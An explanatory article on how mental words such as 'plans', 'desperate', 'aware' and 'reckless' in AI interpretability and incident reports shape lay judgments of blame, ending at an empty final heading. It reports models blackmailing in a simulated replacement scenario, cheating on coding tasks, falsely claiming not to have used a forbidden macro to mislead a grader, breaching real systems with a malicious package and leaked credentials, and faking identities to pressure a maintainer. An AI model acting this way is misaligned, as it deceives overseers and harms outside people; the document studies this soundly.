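# How mental words in AI interpretability reports affect lay judgments of responsibility

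## Interpretability findings, mental words and judgments of responsibility

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers often describe their numerical findings with verbs such as "know", "plan", "want" and "decide", which ordinarily describe minds. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether these words change whom lay people blame when an AI system causes harm, how much they trust the system, and whether they think its interests count. This matters because jurors and legislators cannot check the computations themselves and have to rely on someone's description of them.

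One story recurs in the experiments. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, by Stuart and Kneer (2021), Jarvis, a robot that can make its own decisions, manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. To raise the yield, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The season turns out dry, and many people in the area fall seriously ill. In one version, Jarvis knows about the pollution. *Mindful Explanations*, by Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023), retells the story with an AI model that calculates from agricultural data which fertiliser maximises the yield. This retelling states only that the information about pollution "has an influence on the model's output".

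The same people fall ill in both versions. Readers of the first will see the model as a culprit that foresaw the harm and went ahead, and will naturally want to know why. Readers of the second are more likely to wonder who told the model to maximise yield and nothing else, and whether anyone at Shill & Co. looked at the result. An engineer could defend either sentence as a description of the same machine if "knows" means only that information about the pollution was present and affected the choice, but most readers will take the word to mean more than that.

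### What an interpretability researcher does

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step until it produces the next word. The list at any one step is an activation. Researchers with access to a model can record as many activations as they like, but the numbers come without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

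The labels have to be based on experiments. Suppose the farm's system were a language model, and a researcher wanted to find out whether it registers groundwater pollution. She would give it several hundred passages about contaminated wells and as many about other things, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations carry information about pollution. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and that the network may not use the concept at all.

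To find out, the researcher uses steering. She adds a chosen pattern to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and observes what changes. If the model picks another fertiliser once the pollution pattern is removed, the pattern contributed to the original choice. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a public account of research on the company's Claude models, reports that when researchers replaced the pattern for "Texas" with the one for "California", the model's answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento.

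Many promising patterns fail this test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reports that several AI agents searching for such patterns found ones that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but that very few of these steered the model reliably. Steering that works in one setting may also fail in another. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effect depends heavily on the model's architecture, the layer, the strength of the steering and the prompts, and a pattern that improves one behaviour can disturb another.

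Researchers could describe a good result mechanistically by reporting that a pattern associated with talk of pollution is active when the model chooses a fertiliser, and that removing the pattern changes the choice in a given share of cases. "The model knew" is a stronger claim, and how much stronger depends on the verb. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, discusses "deception", which requires an agent to mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Misleading output establishes only the first condition. Activations are an obvious place to look for the second, and the paper advises caution with the word until someone has found such a representation there.

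### Three stances towards a machine

Using mental words for machines has a respectable defence that does not require the machine to have a mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. A player who knows the program can take the design stance and work out the response by assuming that each part works as designed. In principle, the player could instead take the physical stance and trace the machine's electrical state using the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting chess moves but indispensable for physical failures, such as a loss of power or a fire. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in either way. A player could still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine is rational, crediting it with certain information and goals, and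 working out the best move from there.

Dennett thought it pointless to ask whether a chess computer really has beliefs. A player will make the same predictions whether they speak of the computer's "beliefs" or its "information-store", and the choice between stances is pragmatic. Anyone can switch between them, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the design stance when working on it as an engineer.

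Interpretability research belongs to the design stance, since it tries to recover the functional parts of a system that nobody designed part by part, but reports of it often use the vocabulary of the intentional stance. For Dennett that would be harmless, because he defends the intentional stance only as a way to predict behavior. He wrote that chess players treat the computer as rational regardless of whether it has any place in the community of moral agents.

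Readers who take Dennett's intentional stance may go further than he did. Stuart and Kneer propose the Slippery Slope hypothesis, on which taking this stance towards a robot leads people to see it as a moral agent. In the moderate version, people form this impression quickly and automatically but would withdraw it on reflection. In the strong version, they come to mean the mental words literally. A reminder that "knows" is shorthand might undo most of the damage if the moderate version is right, but it would contradict something readers now believe if the strong version is right.

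### From the writer's word to the reader's belief

Hindennach and colleagues distinguish *mind attribution*, a writer's use of mental words for an AI system, literally or not, from *mind perception*, a reader's belief that the system has mental capacities. A judgment, such as blame, comes after mind perception, but each of the three can occur without the others. For example, a researcher who writes that a classifier "learned" to recognise cats means that its performance improved with data, and colleagues read it that way. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that people tend to perceive mental capacities in machines by default, especially under high cognitive load. A tired juror may therefore perceive a mind in a system even when it is described in purely mechanical terms.

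An experiment that changes the words and measures only blame doesn't test whether the words make the system seem more like a mind. If blame for the system rises, the words may have had that effect, or readers may have learned from them that somebody or something could foresee the harm. A null result is just as ambiguous, because readers may have ignored the words, or may have perceived a mind and not blamed it.

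People also distinguish between kinds of mental capacity. In the study that established this field's framework, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people to compare pairs of characters, including an infant, a social robot and God, on a single capacity such as pain or joy. The answers varied along two dimensions. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and six others. *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People rate a typical human high on both, a dog high on experience but low on agency, and a robot moderate on agency but low on experience. Later research links perceived agency to moral responsibility and perceived experience to the capacity to be harmed, so a report that a model "plans" should lead readers to different conclusions than a report that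 it "suffers".

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that this method shows how people rank beings and says little about how they divide up mental life. They reproduced the two dimensions with the original procedure. Then they turned the task round and asked each participant to rate many capacities of one being; in the first of four such studies, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities. Three clusters came out every time, which they named body, heart and mind. (The number is still unsettled: *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies that found one, two and three dimensions.)

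The disagreement matters for blame. Weisman and colleagues found that remembering, communicating and working towards a goal belonged to the "mind" cluster, while telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint belonged with pride and guilt under "heart". The older scheme counts all five abilities as agency. If Weisman and colleagues are right, a reader can attribute memory and goals to a system without attributing a conscience to it, and averaging the agency items would hide the difference.

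### Why a perceived mind should affect blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) give the fullest account of the last step. They distinguish blaming an agent from judging that an act was wrong, and observe that blame needs to be justified. Although people can call an act wrong without explaining why, they cannot very well blame someone without giving a reason. Their reasons are largely about what the person caused, intended, knew and could have prevented.

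In the Path Model of blame, a person first notices that an event violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the person may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the person asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the person weighs the agent's reasons, such as self-defence, which lowers blame, or revenge, which raises it. If it was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

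Mental words give readers information at almost every point on this path. "Decided" suggests that the act was intentional, and "wanted" gives a reason for it. "Knew" suggests that the system foresaw the harm and so could have avoided it, even if nobody intended it. A reader told only that information "has an influence on the model's output" learns none of this, is still looking for an agent, and may well settle on the company.

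In this theory, however, an agent is eligible for blame only if the norm applies to it because of its role or identity, and if it can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its behaviour. Infants do not meet these conditions. A reader who thinks AI systems don't meet them either can accept every mental word in a report and blame the system no more than before.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, applied the Path Model to AI cases. Their 199 US participants acted as mock jurors in stories of unintended harm involving generative AI. They answered yes-or-no questions about causation, obligation and capacity for the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, and then divided the fault. The model predicted the order of fault well. When it ranked one party above another, the higher party received at least as much fault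 in 84% of 381 pairs, compared with about 58% if the same shares were shuffled randomly. But it was poor at predicting equal shares. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of 287 pairs.

That test left out the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether jurors who see more of a mind in AI assign the system more fault, and found almost no relation (the rank correlation with perceived agency was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25). This rules out a strong relation between the two measures, but it is weak evidence against a link between mind and blame within a given case, because the questions were about the AI systems participants use every day, not the one in the story, and the two-item agency measure was not very reliable.

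### Cause, blame, liability, trust and moral status

"Responsible" has several senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being accountable, or open to praise or blame for something, from having the basic capacities of a moral agent, being a responsible sort of person, and having a duty to see to something. Causal responsibility is another sense, and the least demanding. In Stuart and Kneer's example, a traffic jam can make a person late without being at fault.

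People also distinguish between cause and blame when they judge AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told one group about a user who instructs an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. The group rated the AI 62 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and 47 for *blame*, the judgment that someone is at fault. It rated the user 82 and 87.

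*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and a party can be liable for much more than its own share of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. An AI system cannot be liable under current American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because it is not a legal person. Its supposed knowledge could still affect a case against people, since many legal wrongs require a mental element (mens rea), such as knowledge or recklessness.

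*Trust* is willingness to rely on a system. A farm manager who follows a model's fertiliser recommendations without checking them trusts the model, but may not think it could ever be at fault. *Moral status* is the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. A newborn has moral status, even though people don't blame newborns for what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral status from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for one's conduct, and from moral competence, the capacity to produce fitting moral judgments. A high score for the moral competence of a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether the chatbot has moral status or moral agency.

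### How experiments measure these judgments

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short story and then judge it. Stuart and Kneer wrote twelve versions of the fertiliser story for 513 participants. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether Jarvis ended up harming anyone. Because assignment is random, a difference in average blame between two groups is probably due to the difference between their texts.

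"Jarvis knows this" and "Jarvis does not know this" describe different situations, so a reader who blames the robot more in the first case may be responding sensibly to the facts. Only a comparison of texts that report the same facts in different words can isolate the effect of vocabulary. Vignettes also differ from evidence in court. Jarvis knows something because the narrator says so, whereas "the model knew" in an interpretability report is someone's interpretation of measurements, which an opposing expert can dispute.

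The questions also differ. Stuart and Kneer asked how much blame Jarvis deserves, while Hindennach and colleagues asked how responsible the system is. Responsibility is broader than blame because it also covers future duties, so the latter figures don't measure blame.

The rating scale also affects what counts as a *blame shift*, meaning a rise in blame for the AI system together with a fall for the people or company behind it. With an *independent rating*, participants score each party separately. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales from 0 to 100, and when an AI system came up with bank hacking on its own after a user asked it only to generate money, 50 participants gave the AI a mean blame score of 78 and the user 45, a total of 123. With a *forced-share rating*, blame for all parties must add up to 100%, as when a jury apportions fault. Part of any shift on a forced-share scale is arithmetic,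 because each point added to the AI's share must be taken from another party's, whereas participants using independent scales have to lower the company's score separately.

Forced shares show where people move the blame when the AI system can no longer take any, which independent scores cannot show. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, three mock jurors judging a leaked manuscript initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then learned that the system could not legally be at fault. One juror moved all 15 points to the company. Another spread them over the three remaining parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

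## What interpretability reports say and what was measured

The verbs in interpretability reports describe real findings, each based on a particular measurement, whereas Stuart and Kneer chose the verbs in their fertiliser story to test a hypothesis. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models are convenient for comparing verbs with measurements, because the company often describes the same experiments in both a technical paper and an announcement for the general public.

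### "Plans"

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The evidence comes from rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a pattern associated with "rabbit" was active before the second line began. They had expected the model to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. When they subtracted the pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

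"Plan" here means that the model represents a possible ending early and that this representation shapes the words leading up to it. The word is reasonable, since someone who starts a joke with the punchline in mind is planning in the same sense. But this plan covers one line of verse. The experiment did not show the model weighing consequences or pursuing a goal for any length of time, which is what a juror would probably take "the model planned it" to mean. Anthropic also cautioned that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

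*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a messier result from a later test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers steered the model from "rabbit" towards "mouse" at the end of the first line. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several words, or may matter more at another layer. "Claude plans its rhymes" could describe either model, so a reader can't tell from that sentence that the evidence is cleaner for the earlier one.

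### "Desperate"

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that patterns related to desperation "can drive the model to take unethical actions". To find these patterns, the technical paper's researchers, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*), listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main components of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The result for "desperate" is a list of numbers, called an emotion vector, that represents how activations differ when the text is about a desperate person.

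The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol, and the prompts differed only in the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The finding about unethical actions comes from a simulation in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It is given emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The causal claim is therefore well supported for the snapshot, though the released model rarely behaves this way.

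The word "desperate" suggests more than was measured. A desperate person stays desperate for a while, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that an emotional state persists in the model's activations, although the model can recover one from earlier words. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current words, no matter whose it is. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails and again when it wrote its own reply. In mechanistic terms, a pattern typical of text about desperate people was active as the model wrote the threat, and strengthening that pattern made such threats more common. Readers of "the model was desperate" may also conclude that it felt something, which both publications say the results do not imply.

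### "Is aware it is being evaluated"

Developers test models in simulated emergencies before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so developers want to know how often models recognise tests, including when they write nothing about it. Anthropic reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, its May 2026 announcement of a new method, that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% for real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

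The method, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses three copies of the same language model. Researchers run the first copy, the target model under study, on some text and record an activation, a list of numbers usually taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then insert this activation into the prompt of a second copy, the verbaliser, where a word would normally go, and ask for an explanation of it. The verbaliser produces four or five short snippets of text. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets and produces an estimate of the original activation.

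Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the explanation and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's attempt, the error is the squared distance ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce this error, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, receiving a higher reward when its text leads to a closer match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues express the result as the fraction of variance explained:

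1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations preserve much of the information in an activation, but not all of it.

This training does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to read a passage and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The explanations still had the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with headings,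 after the later training. Some of what makes an explanation read like a train of thought may therefore come from the initial training on summaries rather than from the activations.

#### What the 26% counts

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the responses of the model being studied and generated an explanation for each token. Another model then checked every explanation for signs that the model being studied recognised a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations was flagged, and 26% of the coding problems met that threshold. If flags fell at random, a rate of about 0.6% per explanation would produce that figure.

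The rule makes the percentage sensitive to errors by the grader. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of explanations, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low figure for claude.ai shows that such mistakes must be very rare in ordinary conversations, but it is weaker evidence about coding, where the text looks different.

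Coding sessions allow a closer comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined 50 of Anthropic's internal sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and the method flagged two of them, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, but nobody was evaluating the model in either, so the method had picked up the subject of the conversation. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. The 26% figure is still much higher, though the 4% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 sessions.

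The flagged explanations also vary in how much awareness they suggest. One from the blackmail test reads "this is a safety evaluation context", while one from SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognising the format of a well-known set of problems is a weak kind of awareness, and a model could do it without representing anything about its own situation. The grader's hardest task was to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format.

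Other checks support using the method for comparisons. Steering the model towards "I am being tested" raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise. On the blackmail test, however, measured awareness was lower than what the model had expressed in writing, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. There is good evidence that Claude's activations refer to testing more often during tests than in ordinary use, but how often Claude "is aware" remains unknown, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 26%.

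#### Why the explanations can be wrong

NLA explanations sometimes include details that are not in the input text. One explanation of the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, gave the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once.

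These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, whereas there is no such original for a claim about what the model believes. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer things that are not in the activation and report them as if they were. A probe is a much simpler calculation and is less able to do this. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with independent methods.

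In one case from the paper, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that they had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A second technique, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and gave that answer more weight than the tool's. Someone who relied only on the word "deception" in the explanations would have reported something quite different.

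#### The announcement and the paper

The announcement's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", while the paper's title refers to "explanations of LLM activations". They also describe findings differently. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them, then added a line to its program stating that it had not used one. According to the announcement, NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". In the paper, the explanations "suggest" that the model was reasoning about a presumed grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it.

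The paper calls its measure "NLA-measured awareness" and states that a score of 20% does not mean that 20% of the time the model believes it is being tested. It also states that the rule of flagging any transcript with one hit in 50 is arbitrary. The announcement omits both points, although it warns that explanations of the model's reasoning can be wrong and uses the term "NLA-measured awareness" in a caption.

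The paper uses psychological language too. Its abstract describes cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". The paper adds a definition and a set of warnings, but they appear several pages away from that sentence. A journalist or lawyer who quotes one line from either document will probably omit the warnings.

### Words of fault in incident reports

"Plans" and "is aware" describe what a model represents. Incident reports also use words that imply fault. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.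 Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "behaved recklessly", that its assessment of the situation was "negligent", and that it seems to have "knowingly" taken actions that might be harmful. The post defines recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". (When courts call a person reckless, they usually also mean that the person was aware of the risk.)

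"Negligent" refers to the model's failure to run any systematic test of whether the network was real, and the transcript is enough to establish that failure. "Knowingly" depends on questions that researchers asked only after the incident. They cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At a point shortly after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. At the point where it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. If these answers show what the model knew, "knowingly" describes the decision to upload the package much better than it describes the publishing itself.

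The evidence for recklessness comes from replays in which the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the network was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned the original route every time only when told outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

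A reckless person would act in much the same way, accepting that the target may be real and going ahead anyway. But the replays also fit a system whose sentences about reality have little to do with how it chooses its next action. In that case the model would have no single belief about the network to disregard, and "reckless" would describe its conduct but not its state of mind. The outright statement did change the model's actions, which is evidence against the most extreme version of this reading.

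In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and reported that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its September post, the company concedes that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was the model's own statements. An operational failure is the fault of whoever set up the exercise, whereas recklessness, the September description, is a fault in the model. Anthropic justified the change with new experiments, and it still states that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

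Interpretability contributed little to these conclusions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, NLA explanations suggested that the environment was real. When the model answered questions by insisting that everything was simulated, explanations for 4% of its answers showed stable signs of "rationalization", such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, so these explanations may only describe the text. It considers the evidence inconclusive on its own.

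Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In one run, it created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report, quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty".

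The institute's researchers mostly describe what the model wrote and did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Readers could check each of these statements against a transcript.

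"Dishonesty" is still better supported here than "knowingly" is in the PyPI case, because a fake identity is false whatever the model represents internally. But the word does not describe the role of the people who ran the test, who had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

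### How common the vocabulary is

These examples all come from one company's more striking findings. To see how researchers write more generally, Hindennach and colleagues collected 3,533 articles on explainable AI, the wider field that studies how to explain AI systems' outputs. They extracted 12,893 sentences whose subject was a term such as "model", "algorithm" or "network", because mental verbs are easiest to recognise when the system is their subject.

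The researchers used a language model trained on scientific text to represent each use of a term in its context, and grouped similar uses into 835 clusters. They did this rather than count verbs from a list because the same verb can be mental in one sentence and technical in another. They examined 46 of the clusters by hand, including the largest and those that scored highest and lowest on two existing measures of mental language, and found three types of mind attribution.

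The most common type was metaphorical, with 199 sentences in which a model "learns" or "predicts". Researchers use these verbs as technical terms, interchangeably with "outputs" and "processes". Another 85 sentences attributed agency to a model, mostly in statements that it "made a decision". The remaining 73 attributed awareness, with phrases such as "considers", "takes into account" and "focuses on". Hindennach and colleagues point out that these phrases have no established technical meaning. Readers therefore cannot look up what a model did when they read that it "considers" the groundwater.

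The three types add up to 357 sentences, just under 3% of the total. This percentage can't be used to estimate how common such language is, because the researchers left most of the clusters unexamined and did not randomly choose the 46 they examined. The corpus also ends in April 2020, before chatbots came into wide use, so it contains nothing like the reports on Claude. It does show that researchers were writing that models "decide" and "consider" well before models could hold a conversation.

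The distinction between defined and undefined words also applies to the newer reports. Sofroniew and colleagues define "desperate" by a procedure that another laboratory could follow on its own model. "NLA-measured awareness" is also defined, but the announcement uses "aware" without defining it.

### The case for mental words, and the case against

Anthropic defends psychological vocabulary in its announcement of the emotion research. It accepts that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or excessive attachment, but argues that refusing to do so also has risks. Language models learn from human writing and are then trained to play a character, the assistant. To play it in situations nobody specified, they may draw on what they learned about how people behave. Anthropic argues that calling the model "desperate" therefore points to "a specific, measurable pattern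 of neural activity" with real effects on behaviour, and that people who avoid such words are likely to miss those effects.

In the programming experiments, researchers gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. Steering it with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and in some cases the reasoning it wrote while cheating was calm and methodical. In those cases, monitoring the vector might have given a warning that someone reading only the text would have missed.

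People can also use everyday psychology to predict some results that would otherwise look odd. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so destroyed its own leverage. Furious people sometimes throw away an advantage in the same way. Dennett defended the intentional stance for its usefulness in making this kind of prediction.

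Whether the defence covers "believes" depends on what counts as a belief. A belief should at least respond to evidence and guide action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come close to showing both in a small experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA explanation, turned the change into a steering pattern and added it at a single point in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often with this pattern than with a random one.

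The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured a "latent belief". The pattern seems to carry information about the reward and to affect the choice. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the version of the model that outside customers use. People's beliefs are usually more stable, so "believes" may be a fair summary of one experiment and still mislead readers who expect a belief to hold across situations.

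Hindennach and colleagues object to mental words for a different reason. One purpose of explaining an AI system is to keep people accountable for it, since people set its goals and decide how much it may do unsupervised. An explanation that presents the system as an independent agent works against that purpose, even if it predicts the system's behaviour well. Anthropic's argument is about what researchers may overlook in a model, so it does not address what readers may overlook about the people who built it.

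One case in the NLA research supports both sides. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had become "fixated" on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation, references to Russian appeared in the explanations before the user had written anything that plausibly suggested it. This seemed pathological to the researchers, who suspected a problem with the training data. They later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

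The psychological description helped the researchers work out where to look, as Anthropic claims such descriptions do. But it would have been misleading as a final account of what went wrong. The model answered in Russian because its developer had trained it on faulty examples, which somebody at the company could have caught. The researchers learned this because they had the training data and kept looking. A juror who hears that the model "became fixated" on the user's nationality would have no way to examine that data.

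## Experiments that change only the wording of a description

The clearest evidence that grammar can affect blame comes from *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010). In the study, 236 Stanford students read a story about Mrs Smith, who gets up after dinner in a restaurant and starts a fire. About half read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and the rest read that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The two versions contain the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, but the first is agentive, which means that Mrs Smith is the subject of the verbs that describe the damage.

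Readers of the agentive version gave her an average blame score of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 among the other readers. They also wanted her to pay more towards the restaurant's $1,500 loss, an average of $935 compared with $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average.

People may have said Mrs Smith should pay more only because they blamed her more. To test this, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 other students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as low, middling or high. Agentive grammar still raised the amount students said she should pay by $153.

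Their third study used an event that nearly all of its 589 online participants had heard of, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Participants had to divide the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 39% from people who read that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30% from people who read that "part of the bodice tore". Watching a video of the incident did not noticeably weaken the effect. Chance received nine points less blame in the "he tore" version, while Jackson's share stayed at about 27%. The wording therefore shifted blame between a person and chance, but the study found no sign of a shift between two parties, such as from a company to its AI system.

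The napkin result has been replicated in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two studies with the original texts and a preregistered plan. The American participants again blamed Mrs Smith more, and said she should pay more, after reading the agentive version. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Zagreb, gives these effects as 0.58 and 0.47 standard deviations, close to the originals. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), a conference poster, also reports the effect among undergraduates.

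In Croatian, changing the grammar of the same story raised blame by only 0.18 standard deviations and had no effect on the sum owed. Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident, even one that was her fault. But when Posavec gave 462 Croatian speakers 13 new accident stories, the grammar affected blame in only four and punishment in none. The evidence for the effect is good for the napkin story in English but weaker for other accidents and other languages.

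In 2008 a California judge rejected a complaint about the title of a ballot measure, ruling that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". The experiments suggest that transitive verbs can be prejudicial in English accident reports. Mrs Smith, the person in those reports, obviously has a mind in both versions, so the grammar can only change what readers think she did. A sentence about an AI system may also change whether readers think the system has a mind.

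### "The model considers this"

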